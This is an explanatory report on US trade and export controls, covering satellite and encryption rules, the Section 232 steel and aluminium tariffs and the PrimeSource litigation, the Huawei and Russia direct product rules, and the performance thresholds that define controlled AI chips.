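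The binding ruling came from the Sixth Circuit in April 2000, and federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee must follow it. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, and a district court had upheld the rules against him. The appeals court reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

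Junger's victory was limited. The court left the export rules in place and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the January 2000 changes. It also said that judges should consider what code can do when they weigh the government's security interest. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects code. Neither appeals court ruled on object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Model weights resemble object code more closely than source code.

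### Satellites without American parts

Congress tightened controls on satellites while the administration was loosening those on computers and encryption. In 1998 the House set up a committee to investigate allegations that two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had passed technology to China while using Chinese rockets to launch satellites. That autumn Congress moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's rules to the arms regulations, effective March 1999.

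The move greatly affected foreign manufacturers because the arms regulations, unlike the EAR, have no de minimis rule, as Global Sanctions' *Export Controls* explains. A single controlled American component, even a small electronic part, brought the whole satellite under US jurisdiction. A European company then needed American permission to sell the satellite or launch it abroad, and was unlikely to get it for a launch in China.

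The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by advertising satellites free of parts covered by the arms rules. China launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, on its own rocket in 2007. American manufacturers said the controls were driving their customers away. According to one widely quoted estimate, the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 83 percent in 1999 to 50 percent in 2008. Other estimates differ considerably, depending on whether they count revenue or orders and which satellites they include.

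The share figures cannot show how much of the decline the controls caused, because demand for satellites also slumped after the telecoms boom ended and European manufacturers were becoming more competitive with government help. The satellites built without American parts are better evidence of harm, because their makers gave up familiar suppliers specifically to escape US jurisdiction.

Doing without those suppliers was difficult. In 2013 the American component maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million for breaking the arms rules, partly by exporting radiation-resistant electronics that it had wrongly classified as civilian. Some of these parts had reportedly gone into Thales Alenia Space's supposedly exempt satellites, and the company stopped offering those satellites.

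In January 2013 Congress let the president move commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's rules, and most moved in November 2014. Manufacturers in allied countries regained an allowance for American parts in satellites sold to most of the world. The allowance stayed at zero for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and Congress kept the ban on launching American satellites from China.

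## Steel and aluminium tariffs reach finished goods, 2018–2024

On 8 March 2018 President Trump announced a 25 percent tariff on imported steel and a 10 percent tariff on imported aluminium, both starting on 23 March. He acted under Section 232, which the Commerce Department had not used for more than a decade before it opened investigations into steel and aluminium imports in 2017. Less than two years after the announcement, he extended the tariffs to nails, cables and car bumpers.

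### The security finding

Commerce's steel report defined national security broadly, to cover the power grid, water systems and transport as well as weapons, and estimated that such critical industries used 54 million tonnes of steel a year. Imports supplied more than 30 percent of American consumption, and American mills used about 69.4 percent of their capacity in 2016. Commerce concluded that the mills had to run at 80 percent to earn enough to keep investing, and proposed cutting imports to about 21 percent of the market so that they could reach that level.

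Commerce had reached the opposite conclusion in 2001, when it investigated iron ore and semi-finished steel. *Economic Impact of Section 232 and 301 Tariffs on U.S. Industries*, a 2023 study that the US International Trade Commission wrote for Congress, reports that Commerce found then that no weapons system depended on foreign steel, and that American producers could meet security needs despite serious financial trouble. The 2001 investigation covered fewer products, and imports supplied only 7 percent of semi-finished steel. But Commerce had also changed its reasoning by 2018, when it treated the industry's financial weakness as a security threat in itself.

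The aluminium report made a more specific military argument. It warned that only one of the five remaining American smelters produced the high-purity metal needed for armour plate and aircraft such as the F-35, and that if it closed, the armed forces would have no adequate domestic supplier. But the tariff also applied to ordinary ingots and foil.

### Exemptions, retaliation and quotas

Canada and Mexico were exempt from the start. Before the tariffs took effect, the president also exempted Argentina, Australia, Brazil, the European Union and South Korea while talks continued. On 1 June 2018 he ended the exemptions for Canada, Mexico and the EU.

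Canada, China, the EU, India, Mexico, Russia and Turkey responded with tariffs on American goods and complaints to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Norway and Switzerland filed complaints but did not retaliate. In August the president doubled the tariff on Turkish steel to 50 percent, and it stayed there for nine months.

Quotas gradually replaced many of the tariffs. South Korea, Brazil and Argentina accepted fixed annual limits on their steel exports to the United States from June 2018. Canada and Mexico regained their exemptions in May 2019 and dropped their retaliatory tariffs. From January 2022 the EU could ship about 3.3 million tonnes of steel a year without the tariff and paid 25 percent on anything above that. Japan and Britain got similar deals within months, and the EU and Britain withdrew their retaliatory tariffs.

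The European deal required the raw steel to be melted and poured in an EU country. A pipe made in Italy from Indian steel therefore did not qualify, and importers had to trace where the steel in a product came from.

American companies could also ask Commerce to exclude a product that domestic mills did not make in sufficient quantity or quality. Each exclusion lasted a year and covered only the company that requested it. In December 2020 Commerce added 108 steel exclusions that any importer could use.

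All this greatly reduced the tariff's reach. By one estimate, the United States imported $29.0 billion of the covered steel products in 2017. From March 2018 to the end of 2021, importers paid the tariff on $37.4 billion of these products, about $10 billion a year. Steel imports fell by only 17 percent by volume between 2017 and 2021, so exemptions, quotas and exclusions probably account for most of the difference.

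### Thirteen new product codes

The 2018 tariffs did not cover finished goods such as nails. On 24 January 2020 the president extended them to some finished goods, starting on 8 February. The extension covered 13 product codes. Nine were on the steel list and six on the aluminium list, with two on both, for bumper stampings and for body stampings for tractors. The rest covered nails, staples and similar fasteners, and aluminium wire and cable.

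Section 232 allows this because, after Commerce investigates an "article", the president may restrict imports of that article "and its derivatives". Congress added derivatives in 1958 to stop such goods from undermining a restriction, according to *Section 232 Duties Expanded to Certain Derivative Articles* (2020), a client note by the law firm Kelley Drye.

*Proclamation 9980* (Federal Register, 2020) gives the definition of a derivative product that Commerce used. Steel or aluminium had to make up, on average, at least two-thirds of the cost of the product's materials. Imports of the product also had to have risen since June 2018, compared with the two previous years, by more than the 4 percent average increase for all American imports. A steel shelf was therefore not a derivative if imports of shelves had stayed flat, even if it had the same metal content as a box of nails.

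The proclamation reports these increases in import volume:

| Product group | June 2018–May 2019, against a year earlier | Same period, against two years earlier | January–November 2019, against the same months of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel nails, tacks, staples | 33% | 29% | 23% |
| Aluminium stranded wire and cable | 152% | 52% | 127% |
| Bumper and body stampings | 38% | 56% | 37% |

Commerce concluded that foreign producers had increased these shipments to get around the tariffs on the metals. The figures are consistent with that but do not establish a motive. A tariff on steel raises American nail makers' costs, so foreign nails would gain customers even if no foreign company had changed its plans. In either case, American steel mills sell less steel to American nail makers, which was the government's underlying concern. The 152 percent increase in aluminium wire imports also exaggerates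 the trend, because those imports had fallen by about 40 percent, to an unusually low level, in the year before the tariffs.

The new tariffs covered only about $450 million of imports a year. Most countries with an exemption or quota for a metal were also exempt from the tariffs on its derivatives, but Commerce could act against any exempt country whose shipments surged.

### PrimeSource and the deadlines

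PrimeSource Building Products, which imports nails, challenged the extension in court, as did Oman Fasteners and the Huttig companies. They argued that the president had missed the 105-day limit for acting on a Section 232 report, because Commerce had delivered its steel report on 11 January 2018, two years before the tariff on nails. They also pointed out that neither the report nor the original proclamation had examined derivatives.

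The Court of International Trade, which hears customs disputes, ruled for the importers in 2021. It held that the deadlines applied to any new burden on imports, even one that modified a plan adopted on time. Since the government conceded it was relying only on the 2018 report, the nail tariff came too late. The court ordered refunds with interest where customs had closed the entries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Section 232 Duties on Steel Derivative Products Upheld*.

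Later in 2021, a ruling by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for trade cases, cast doubt on the importers' victory. In *Transpacific Steel LLC v. United States*, the court upheld the doubled tariff on Turkish steel, holding that a president who adopts a plan on time may add to it later to pursue the same goal. The trade court then suspended its judgments on the nail tariff, but noted that the cases differed. The Turkish case involved a higher rate on the same goods seven months after the report, while the nail case involved new goods after two years.

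In *PrimeSource Building Products, Inc. v. United States* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that neither difference mattered. The statute requires an investigation of the article but not of its derivatives, and it does not limit action on derivatives to the first round of measures. The 2018 proclamation had called the steel tariff "an important first step" and told Commerce to keep monitoring imports, so the court treated the nail tariff as part of a continuing plan. At the hearing, the importers' side agreed that the economic mechanism was "not complicated": foreign mills facing the tariff sold their steel to foreign nail makers instead.

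The importers also objected that the president had taxed some derivatives and spared others, and that the government had withheld Commerce's updated figures. The court replied that it could not review the president's factual findings or his choice of remedy. It also rejected the argument that this reading gave the president unconstitutional power, citing a 1976 Supreme Court decision that upheld an earlier version of Section 232. The case ended on 30 October 2023, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Hear Section 232 Steel Appeal* (2023).

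A president can therefore add derivatives years after the original investigation, without opening a new one or publishing the evidence. The original plan must still have been adopted on time, and the additions must serve its goal. The judges left open what would happen if the original finding had become "stale". They also did not define "derivative", so later administrations can drop the two-thirds test.

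### Why protection spreads downstream

Economists call it cascading protection when a duty on an input leads the industries that use it to seek duties of their own. Bernard Hoekman and Michael Leidy coined the term in 1992. In their model, those industries may not oppose the original duty if they expect to get protection too.

Erbahar and Zi (2015), in *Cascading Trade Protection*, worked out when an input duty most increases an industry's gain from protection:

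$$\text{extra gain} \approx \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}\,E\,M(1-M)\times \beta\,m\,t$$

The last three terms approximate the rise in the industry's costs. If steel makes up 40 percent of a nail maker's costs ($\beta$), imports supply 30 percent of the steel ($m$) and the duty is 25 percent ($t$), costs rise by about 3 percent. The other terms describe the market for nails: domestic spending on them ($E$), the import share ($M$) and how readily buyers switch between brands ($\sigma$). The extra gain is largest when imports have half the market, because an industry facing few imports has little to fear from foreign rivals, and one facing a great many has reason to seek protection even without the steel duty.

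To test the theory, Erbahar and Zi used 1,167 American trade cases opened between 1988 and 2013. Most were anti-dumping cases, in which domestic producers accuse foreign rivals of selling below fair value. They matched the products to government tables showing what each of 486 industries buys from the others. They then estimated whether an industry was more likely to petition if its inputs had faced new duties in the previous three years, controlling for the industry's usual tendency to petition and for conditions that affected all industries in a given year, such as recessions. Because American law gives users of an input no formal say in an investigation of it, they treat the input duties as outside the buying industry's control.

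Between 1997 and 2013, the average industry in the main sample had a 13 percent chance of opening a case in any year. Duties on inputs raised that chance by about 3 percentage points for the median downstream industry. A measure on iron and steel mills raised it by 9.7 points for companies that draw steel wire, because that steel makes up about a third of their costs. Future duties on inputs had no significant effect on current petitions, which supports the view that the input duties prompted the petitions.

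Without the primary metals sector, however, the effect was no longer statistically significant, so the study is good evidence about steel and its users but weak evidence that protection cascades in other industries. Its simulated consumer losses, 1.04 percent with cascading and 0.55 percent without, also need caution, because the higher figure exceeds another economist's estimate of the loss from ending trade altogether.

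The 2018 tariffs produced the expected demand for protection. In a February 2020 update to a 2016 column on their research, Erbahar and Zi cite the economist Chad Bown's finding that metal-using industries sought trade protection against $5 billion of imports between April 2018 and December 2019. That was more than ten times the value of the trade covered by the 13 new codes.

### Gains for metal producers, losses for their customers

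The 2023 USITC study estimated what American industry would have produced without the steel and aluminium tariffs. Its model covered the two metals and the industries for which either one made up more than 5 percent of costs. These are its yearly averages for 2018–2021:

| Effect of the tariffs | Steel | Aluminium |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of covered imports | −24.0% | −31.1% |
| Average US price | +2.4% | +1.6% |
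| US production, by quantity | +1.9% | +3.6% |
| US production, by value | +$1.5 billion | +$1.3 billion |

Industries that used the metals produced $3.4 billion less a year, more than the $2.8 billion metal producers gained. Makers of industrial machinery, hand tools and car brake and steering parts were among the worst affected. The average loss was small in percentage terms. According to MSCI, a metals industry association, the study found that downstream production fell by 0.6 percent and prices rose by 0.2 percent.

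The USITC warns that these figures don't measure the tariffs' overall effect, because its analysis left out retaliation, long-term investment and any benefit to national security. The Alliance for American Manufacturing, which supports the tariffs, stresses those omissions in its *AAM Statement* and welcomes the rise in metal output.

Mills would have needed to make about 15 percent more steel to meet the government's target of using 80 percent of their capacity, up from 69.4 percent, if capacity had stayed the same. In the study's estimate, the tariffs raised production by 1.9 percent. Mills used more of their capacity in 2021 than in any of the previous 13 years, but the tariffs explain only a small part of the increase in production since 2017.

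Estimates of the effect on jobs vary much more. The economists Lydia Cox and Kadee Russ estimate that the tariffs led to the loss of up to 75,000 jobs. Tax Foundation's *How the Section 232 Tariffs on Steel and Aluminum Harmed the Economy* (2024), which cites them, calculates that repeal would create just over 4,000 jobs in the long run. Both estimates imply a net loss, but they differ too much to establish its size.

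### Who decides what security requires

On 9 December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. They found that the metal tariffs broke American commitments and that the security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods, did not excuse them.

That exception lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The United States argued that those words leave the whole decision to that government. The panels pointed to the conditions that follow, such as acting in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". They held that a panel can judge for itself whether such an emergency exists, and that a worldwide glut of steel was not serious enough to be one.

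The Biden administration, which had kept the tariffs, rejected the rulings. It said that each state must judge its own security and that it would not remove the tariffs in response to the dispute. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. The appeal kept the rulings from becoming binding.

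The American argument applies equally to export controls. Three days after the steel rulings, China filed a WTO complaint against the new American restrictions on chip exports. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security.

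## Goods made abroad with American technology: Huawei and Russia, 2019–2024

After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), Huawei's most important chipmaker, kept supplying it. TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, produced the processors for Huawei's best phones in Taiwan. BIS rewrote the foreign direct product rule twice in 2020 to stop those deliveries, and in 2022 it applied the same method to a whole country, Russia.

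### One phone chip under three rules

In 2019, TSMC could ship Huawei a phone processor without a US license even if HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, had designed it with American software and TSMC had made it in a plant full of American machines. Such a chip's controlled US content was far below the 25 percent threshold. The 1959 direct product rule generally covered only goods that BIS controlled for national security reasons, which did not include phone processors.

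The first repair took effect on 15 May 2020. Its text in the Federal Register (2020) sets two conditions for a chip from a foreign plant, besides the seller's knowledge that the chip is going to Huawei:

- Equipment essential to making the chip is the direct product of US technology or software under any of 16 listed codes.
- The chip is the direct product of technology or software, such as a chip design, that Huawei or a listed affiliate produced or developed.

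The 16 codes include fairly ordinary electronics technology, and a machine made from such technology counts whether it was built in Japan or California. HiSilicon's processor met both conditions, so TSMC needed a licence to deliver it. BIS let chips already in production on 15 May leave the plant without a licence until 14 September.

Huawei could still buy processors designed by other companies. If the Taiwanese designer MediaTek sold it a standard model, made in the same plant on the same machines, the second condition was not met and nobody needed a licence. Companies pointed out such routes in comments to BIS on the May rule, and BIS accepted that the gap was unfair to sellers whose comparable chips did need a licence.

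The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) closed the gap on 17 August by dropping the condition about design. The technology test stayed much the same. An item now needed a licence if the seller knew it would go into, or help to develop or produce, any part or equipment that Huawei made, bought or ordered. It also needed one if Huawei was a party to the deal, for instance as purchaser or end user. The MediaTek processor met the new test, as would a Korean memory chip sold to an assembler in Vietnam if the seller knew the assembler would put it into a Huawei phone.

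An industry association asked BIS to exempt chips based on technology that had been on the market since 2011 or earlier. BIS refused, but it agreed to review sales case by case if the item could support only 4G or older networks. It presumed denial for everything else. The American chip designer Qualcomm received permission to sell Huawei 4G processors that November. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers, although that figure does not show how much they shipped.

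### Huawei's decline and return

Huawei had prepared for a cut-off. Its inventories grew by 73 percent in 2019, to about 167 billion yuan, and it collected as many finished chips as it could before the September 2020 deadline. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after 15 May that year.

The stockpile only delayed the fall in Huawei's phone sales. Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019, 189 million in 2020 and some 35 million in 2021. Revenue from its consumer business halved in 2021, to 243 billion yuan. The chip rules caused only part of this decline. After the 2019 listing, new Huawei phones could no longer carry Google's apps, which hurt sales outside China. In November 2020 Huawei also sold its cheaper brand, Honor, whose phones then dropped out of its totals. Huawei attributed the sale to the shortage of components, so the chip rules were partly responsible for the loss of Honor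 too.

On 29 August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone. The Canadian company TechInsights took one apart and found a processor made by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC had used a 7-nanometre process, a generation that TSMC had brought into mass production in 2018. Huawei's last processor from TSMC, in 2020, had used the more advanced 5-nanometre process. Three years after the cut-off, Huawei could again make a competitive phone, but with a chip from an older generation. Its consumer revenue in 2024 was still about 30 percent below the 2020 level.

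SMIC may have needed an American licence for that processor, because the August 2020 rule covers plants anywhere outside the United States, including China, and SMIC's plants contain American machines. A senior Commerce official told Congress in March 2024 that SMIC had potentially broken US law. TSMC, which depended on American equipment and customers, had obeyed the same rule at once. SMIC had itself been on the Entity List since December 2020 and had much less to lose.

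### The Seagate penalty

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed its largest penalty under the Huawei rules for sales of hard disk drives to Huawei. Only three companies could make the drives, and two stopped selling to Huawei after the August 2020 rule. The third, the American company Seagate, announced that September that it saw no particular restriction on such sales. It then became Huawei's only supplier and signed a three-year cooperation agreement, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters*. By the end of September 2021, Seagate had sold Huawei 7.4 million drives for $1.1 billion, in 429 violations.

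Seagate had looked only at the last stage of its manufacturing. BIS had written in August 2020 that any listed machine involved in any production stage, including inspection and testing, counted as essential. In Free Malaysia Today's *US says Seagate may have flouted laws with Huawei deals* (2022), an unnamed source complained that this reading covered equipment used on any component, however early in production. Seagate used a laser system to check its disks for tiny pits and bumps, and ion-beam machines to etch and coat parts of the recording heads. All of these machines were direct products of listed US technology. One equipment supplier told Seagate about the rule in January 2021, but the shipments continued.

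In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over five years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) puts the penalty at more than twice the company's estimated profit on the sales. The legal maximum, twice the value of the sales, would have been about $2.2 billion. Because Seagate settled and admitted the conduct, no court decided in this case how far back in production the rule extends.

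Most other suppliers complied without being penalized. Micron, STMicroelectronics and several Japanese chipmakers stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September 2020. Seagate's rivals saw it take over their business with Huawei, and BIS did not act against Seagate for two and a half years.

### A rule for a whole country

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and BIS announced a direct product rule for all of Russia the same day. The rule covered a foreign-made item bound for Russia if the item was the direct product of US technology or software on the control list, or came from a plant whose essential equipment was such a product. The item also needed its own code on the control list, which excluded goods in the residual class EAR99. For military buyers that BIS named, the rule also covered almost all EAR99 goods. The first version applied to electronics, computers,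 aircraft parts and other advanced goods. BIS added Belarus in March and extended the rule to the whole control list in April.

BIS exempted exports from countries that adopted similar controls. The first list had 32 countries: the 27 members of the European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand. South Korea was not on it, so its electronics companies faced American licensing requirements for goods made in Korea. Within about a week, its government promised matching controls and secured an exemption.

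This avoided a repeat of the 1982 pipeline dispute. In 2022 a German machine maker dealt with German officials, who enforced a European ban on much the same goods. But the exemption depended on where an item was exported from, so goods exported from the company's factory in China did not qualify.

The control list was a poor guide to what Russian arms factories needed. In May 2022 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told senators that Ukrainians had found Russian military equipment full of chips taken from dishwashers and refrigerators. Such appliances are classed as EAR99, which means they are not on the control list, so BIS began to list ordinary goods by tariff code, starting that month with industrial products. In February 2023 it added household appliances, such as microwave ovens. It also listed the codes of simple parts found in Iranian drones and extended the direct product rule to foreign-made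 parts under those codes.

It is hard to know how many of the chips in Russian weapons came out of appliances. By early 2024 Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had documented almost 2,800 foreign parts from captured weapons. Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, report that 72 percent came from American companies and only 4 percent from Chinese ones. Those figures classify parts by manufacturer, so they do not distinguish a chip pulled from a dishwasher from one bought through a distributor.

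The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan also agreed on a common high-priority list, which had 45 tariff codes in September 2023 and later 50. Its top tier consists of integrated circuits. Lower tiers include radio equipment, bearings, machines for making electronics, and computer-controlled machine tools. Tariff codes are easy for customs officers and banks to use because they appear on the paperwork for every shipment. But they are imprecise, since the same code can cover a chip for a guided missile and one for a toy.

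### How the goods reached Russia

Bilousova and colleagues, who include researchers at the KSE Institute in Kyiv, traced the trade through Russian customs records of individual shipments. Before the invasion, Russia imported $1.04 billion of the 45 priority goods a month. Imports fell to $565 million a month from March to July 2022, then recovered. The study gives an average of $932 million a month for January to October 2023, 10 percent below the pre-invasion level, but its total of $8.77 billion for those ten months implies an average of $877 million.

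The pre-invasion average also needs adjusting because it includes the last quarter of 2021, when Russia was preparing for war and imported $1.59 billion of these goods a month. Without that quarter, the average is about $890 million a month. Russia therefore spent roughly as much per month on these goods in 2023 as it had in ordinary months before the invasion.

The records also show how the goods moved. Here "coalition" means the countries that had adopted controls:

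| Stage of supply, January–October 2023 | Coalition share | Mainland China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the manufacturer | 43.9% | 41.0% |
| Place of manufacture | 20.9% | 63.1% |
| Final seller to Russia | 9.7% | 38.0% |
| Place of dispatch to Russia | 4.8% | 53.2% |

Sellers in Hong Kong accounted for another 30.9 percent of final sales. In a typical case, an American company's chip might be made in Asia, sold to a distributor, and finally shipped from China by a Hong Kong trader. Factories in third countries made 26.8 percent of the goods for coalition companies. American law could cover such goods through the direct product rule, and Bilousova and colleagues urged the allies to extend their own laws in the same way. Some of the trade may have been legal because the controls had exemptions, but the records also miss part of Russia's trade with its customs union partners, such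 as Kazakhstan.

Countries close to Russia attracted suspicion because their trade grew so fast. Simola (2023), in *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products*, found that exports from Central Asia and the Caucasus grew dramatically but still made up only a moderate share of Russia's imports. China supplied by far the most.

After 2023, detailed Russian records became too incomplete for this method. For *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) instead added up what other countries reported selling to Russia. On this measure, imports of priority goods were down by more than half for an extended period, and about three quarters of what remained came from China. The measure misses a good deal of trade because the United Arab Emirates publishes no product-level figures and governments under American pressure have reason to hide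 sales to Russia. Comparing the drop with the 2024 study's results therefore cannot show that enforcement improved.

Two other studies seem to disagree about whether the controls worked because they measure different things. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) compared imports of each combination of product and supplying country before and after the invasion. Imports of the banned combinations fell by 55 percent relative to the others, and rerouting did not fully make up for the loss. Another version of the paper, *Trade Sanctions* (2025), puts the fall at 62 percent.

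Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, found that countries that had not imposed sanctions had fully replaced the volume Russia lost by 2023 for 37 percent of all sanctioned products and 73 percent of those on the high-priority list. These percentages give every product equal weight, so a type of bearing counts as much as the main category of processors. The replacements may also have been of lower quality, since many of the new suppliers were cheap.

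### What Russia paid

The new routes raised Russia's costs sharply. Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that prices of priority goods rose by 122 percent, and they attribute most of the general rise in Russian import prices to sellers' larger margins. Korhonen and Simola's *From sanctions to price surges* (2025) found often drastic increases even on goods from countries that had imposed no sanctions. For example, between 2021 and 2024 the value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76 percent while the quantity fell by 13 percent, according to Bank of Finland figures in Fortune (2025). The price per bearing had doubled. The KSE Institute's 2024 study measures spending in dollars, which therefore overstates how many goods arrived.

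A later edition of the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) compares what Russia pays China for priority goods with what China's other customers pay. The mark-up reached about 300 percent in 2025, so Russia paid about four times as much. Russia's mark-up across all its suppliers, measured against world prices, was below 50 percent for most of the war. The smaller figure is a better guide to the cost of the controls, because the larger one partly reflects how cheaply China sells to everyone else.

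Both figures are based on average prices within a tariff code, so if Russia switched to better models, that would look like a mark-up. Russia already paid more than China's other customers in 2021, before most of the controls existed. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about what caused the increase.

Russia made more weapons despite the controls. The Ukrainian government estimated that Russian missile production rose from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 a month by the end of 2023. Production might have grown faster without the controls, but nobody has measured by how much.

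Pressure on banks sometimes worked faster than controls on goods. A presidential order of December 2023 allowed the United States to punish foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. India's sales to Russia of one group of priority electronics never exceeded about $10 million a month in 2023, but reached $137 million in August 2024. The US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks in July. Risinger and colleagues show that sales were down to $7 million by September.

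### With and without the allies

Agreement among the allies nearly ended direct sales to Russia. Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Poland had been major suppliers of priority goods, and their reported exports to Russia collapsed soon after the invasion. The United States would have struggled to achieve that alone, because thousands of European exporters would have had to obey American rules whether or not their own governments supported them. The agreement also made companies that stopped selling to Russia less likely to be replaced by competitors in other allied countries.

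But the United States cut off Huawei without any such agreement. In 2020 only TSMC and Samsung could make the kind of processors Huawei wanted, and both relied on American equipment and customers. Huawei also needed tens of millions of advanced chips a year, too many to buy quietly through small traders. The small number of possible suppliers probably mattered more to the outcome than how many governments took part.

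Russia's arms makers mostly wanted cheap, widely sold parts. The coalition could not stop distributors' customers from reselling them, and China, where most of the goods were made, had not joined it. Russian spending on priority goods had returned to its pre-invasion level by late 2022. Huawei, by contrast, waited three years for a replacement chip, and got one only because SMIC already had the foreign machines to make it.

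## Defining a controlled AI chip, 2022–2024

The Huawei rules applied to particular buyers, so most other Chinese companies could still order Nvidia's fastest AI chips. On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted the chips themselves. A seller now needed a licence to send an advanced AI chip to anyone in China, and BIS would normally refuse it. BIS therefore had to define an advanced AI chip in terms that an exporter could check against a datasheet.

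### Fast chips with fast links

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created ECCN 3A090 for chips that met two conditions. First, the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed, had to be at least 4,800. A chip could reach that threshold with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Second, the chip had to be able to exchange data with chips other than memory at a combined rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second.

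The second condition was there because the thousands of chips that train a large model constantly pass results to one another, so slow links leave fast chips idle.

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, only just met both conditions. It scored 4,992 for speed, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, which was an A100 with its links cut to 400. The ordinary connection to the host computer added 64, for a total of 464. The H800 followed in 2023 and was a version of the newer and much faster H100 with its links also cut to 400. Both replacements could calculate as fast as the originals on the short numbers used in AI.

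Chinese chip designers also slowed their products to fit the limits, according to Hackaday's *Chinese Chips Are Being Artificially Slowed to Dodge US Export Regulations* (2022). They relied on foreign plants such as TSMC's, and a new direct product rule covered chips made there.

The H800's slower links were a modest handicap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. By then BIS had already changed its definition of a controlled chip, because it had concluded that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training as the controlled ones.

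### Total processing performance and density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the link test and defined speed more carefully. Companies had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning in the industry. The new measure, total processing performance (TPP), counts one specific calculation, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

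MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate calculations the chip can do per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because datasheets count each calculation as two operations, so an exporter can usually multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. If the chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Exporters ignore the faster speeds that manufacturers advertise for data containing many zeros.

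A limit on TPP alone would let a buyer assemble the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. BIS therefore added a second measure:

$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{applicable die area in mm}^2}$$

The area includes all the processor silicon made with the three-dimensional transistors used in advanced manufacturing. The two measures together define two tiers:

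| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for shipping upper-tier data-centre chips to China. Sellers could ship lower-tier chips there under a licence exception if they notified BIS in advance and the government raised no objection during a 25-day review. The exception did not cover military buyers.

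The rules were looser for consumer chips. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres was exempt if its TPP was below 4,800, and needed only the advance notice if it was above. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scored about 5,300, and Nvidia soon released a slower version for China that scored about 4,700. CNAS's *America's Commercial Sanctions on China Could Get Much Worse* had warned that a test of computing power alone, though simpler, could also cover gaming chips.

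Under the exemption, products built on the same chip design could be treated differently. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card, has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of about 6.6, which puts it in the upper tier. The RTX 4070, a gaming card built on the same chip design, has nearly the same figures but was exempt because Nvidia sold it to gamers.

### The A100, H100 and H20

These results come from the published 16-bit speeds and silicon areas of Nvidia's chips. The A100, for example, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by the bit length of 16 gives 4,992, and dividing that by the chip's area of 826 square millimetres gives a density of 6.04.

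| Chip | Speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Links (GB/s) | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 600 | Controlled | Upper tier |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 400 | Free | Upper tier |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Controlled | Upper tier |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | Free | Upper tier |
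| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | 900 | Free | Free |

Both upper-tier limits were just below the A100's figures. The H100 was far above both, at 3.3 times the 4,800 limit. The H100 and the later H200, which has the same processor and more memory, exceed the lowest threshold, 1,600, almost tenfold. The think tank IFP says they exceed the thresholds in general by that much, but this is true only of the lowest one. The new rule also covered AMD's MI250X and MI300 and Intel's Gaudi 2, according to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*.

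Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule. Its TPP is 1.3 percent below 2,400, the minimum for the first line of the lower tier. Its TPP exceeds the second line's minimum of 1,600, but that line covers only chips with a density of at least 3.2, and the H20's is lower. A chip with the same TPP and an area of 740 square millimetres or less would have been controlled.

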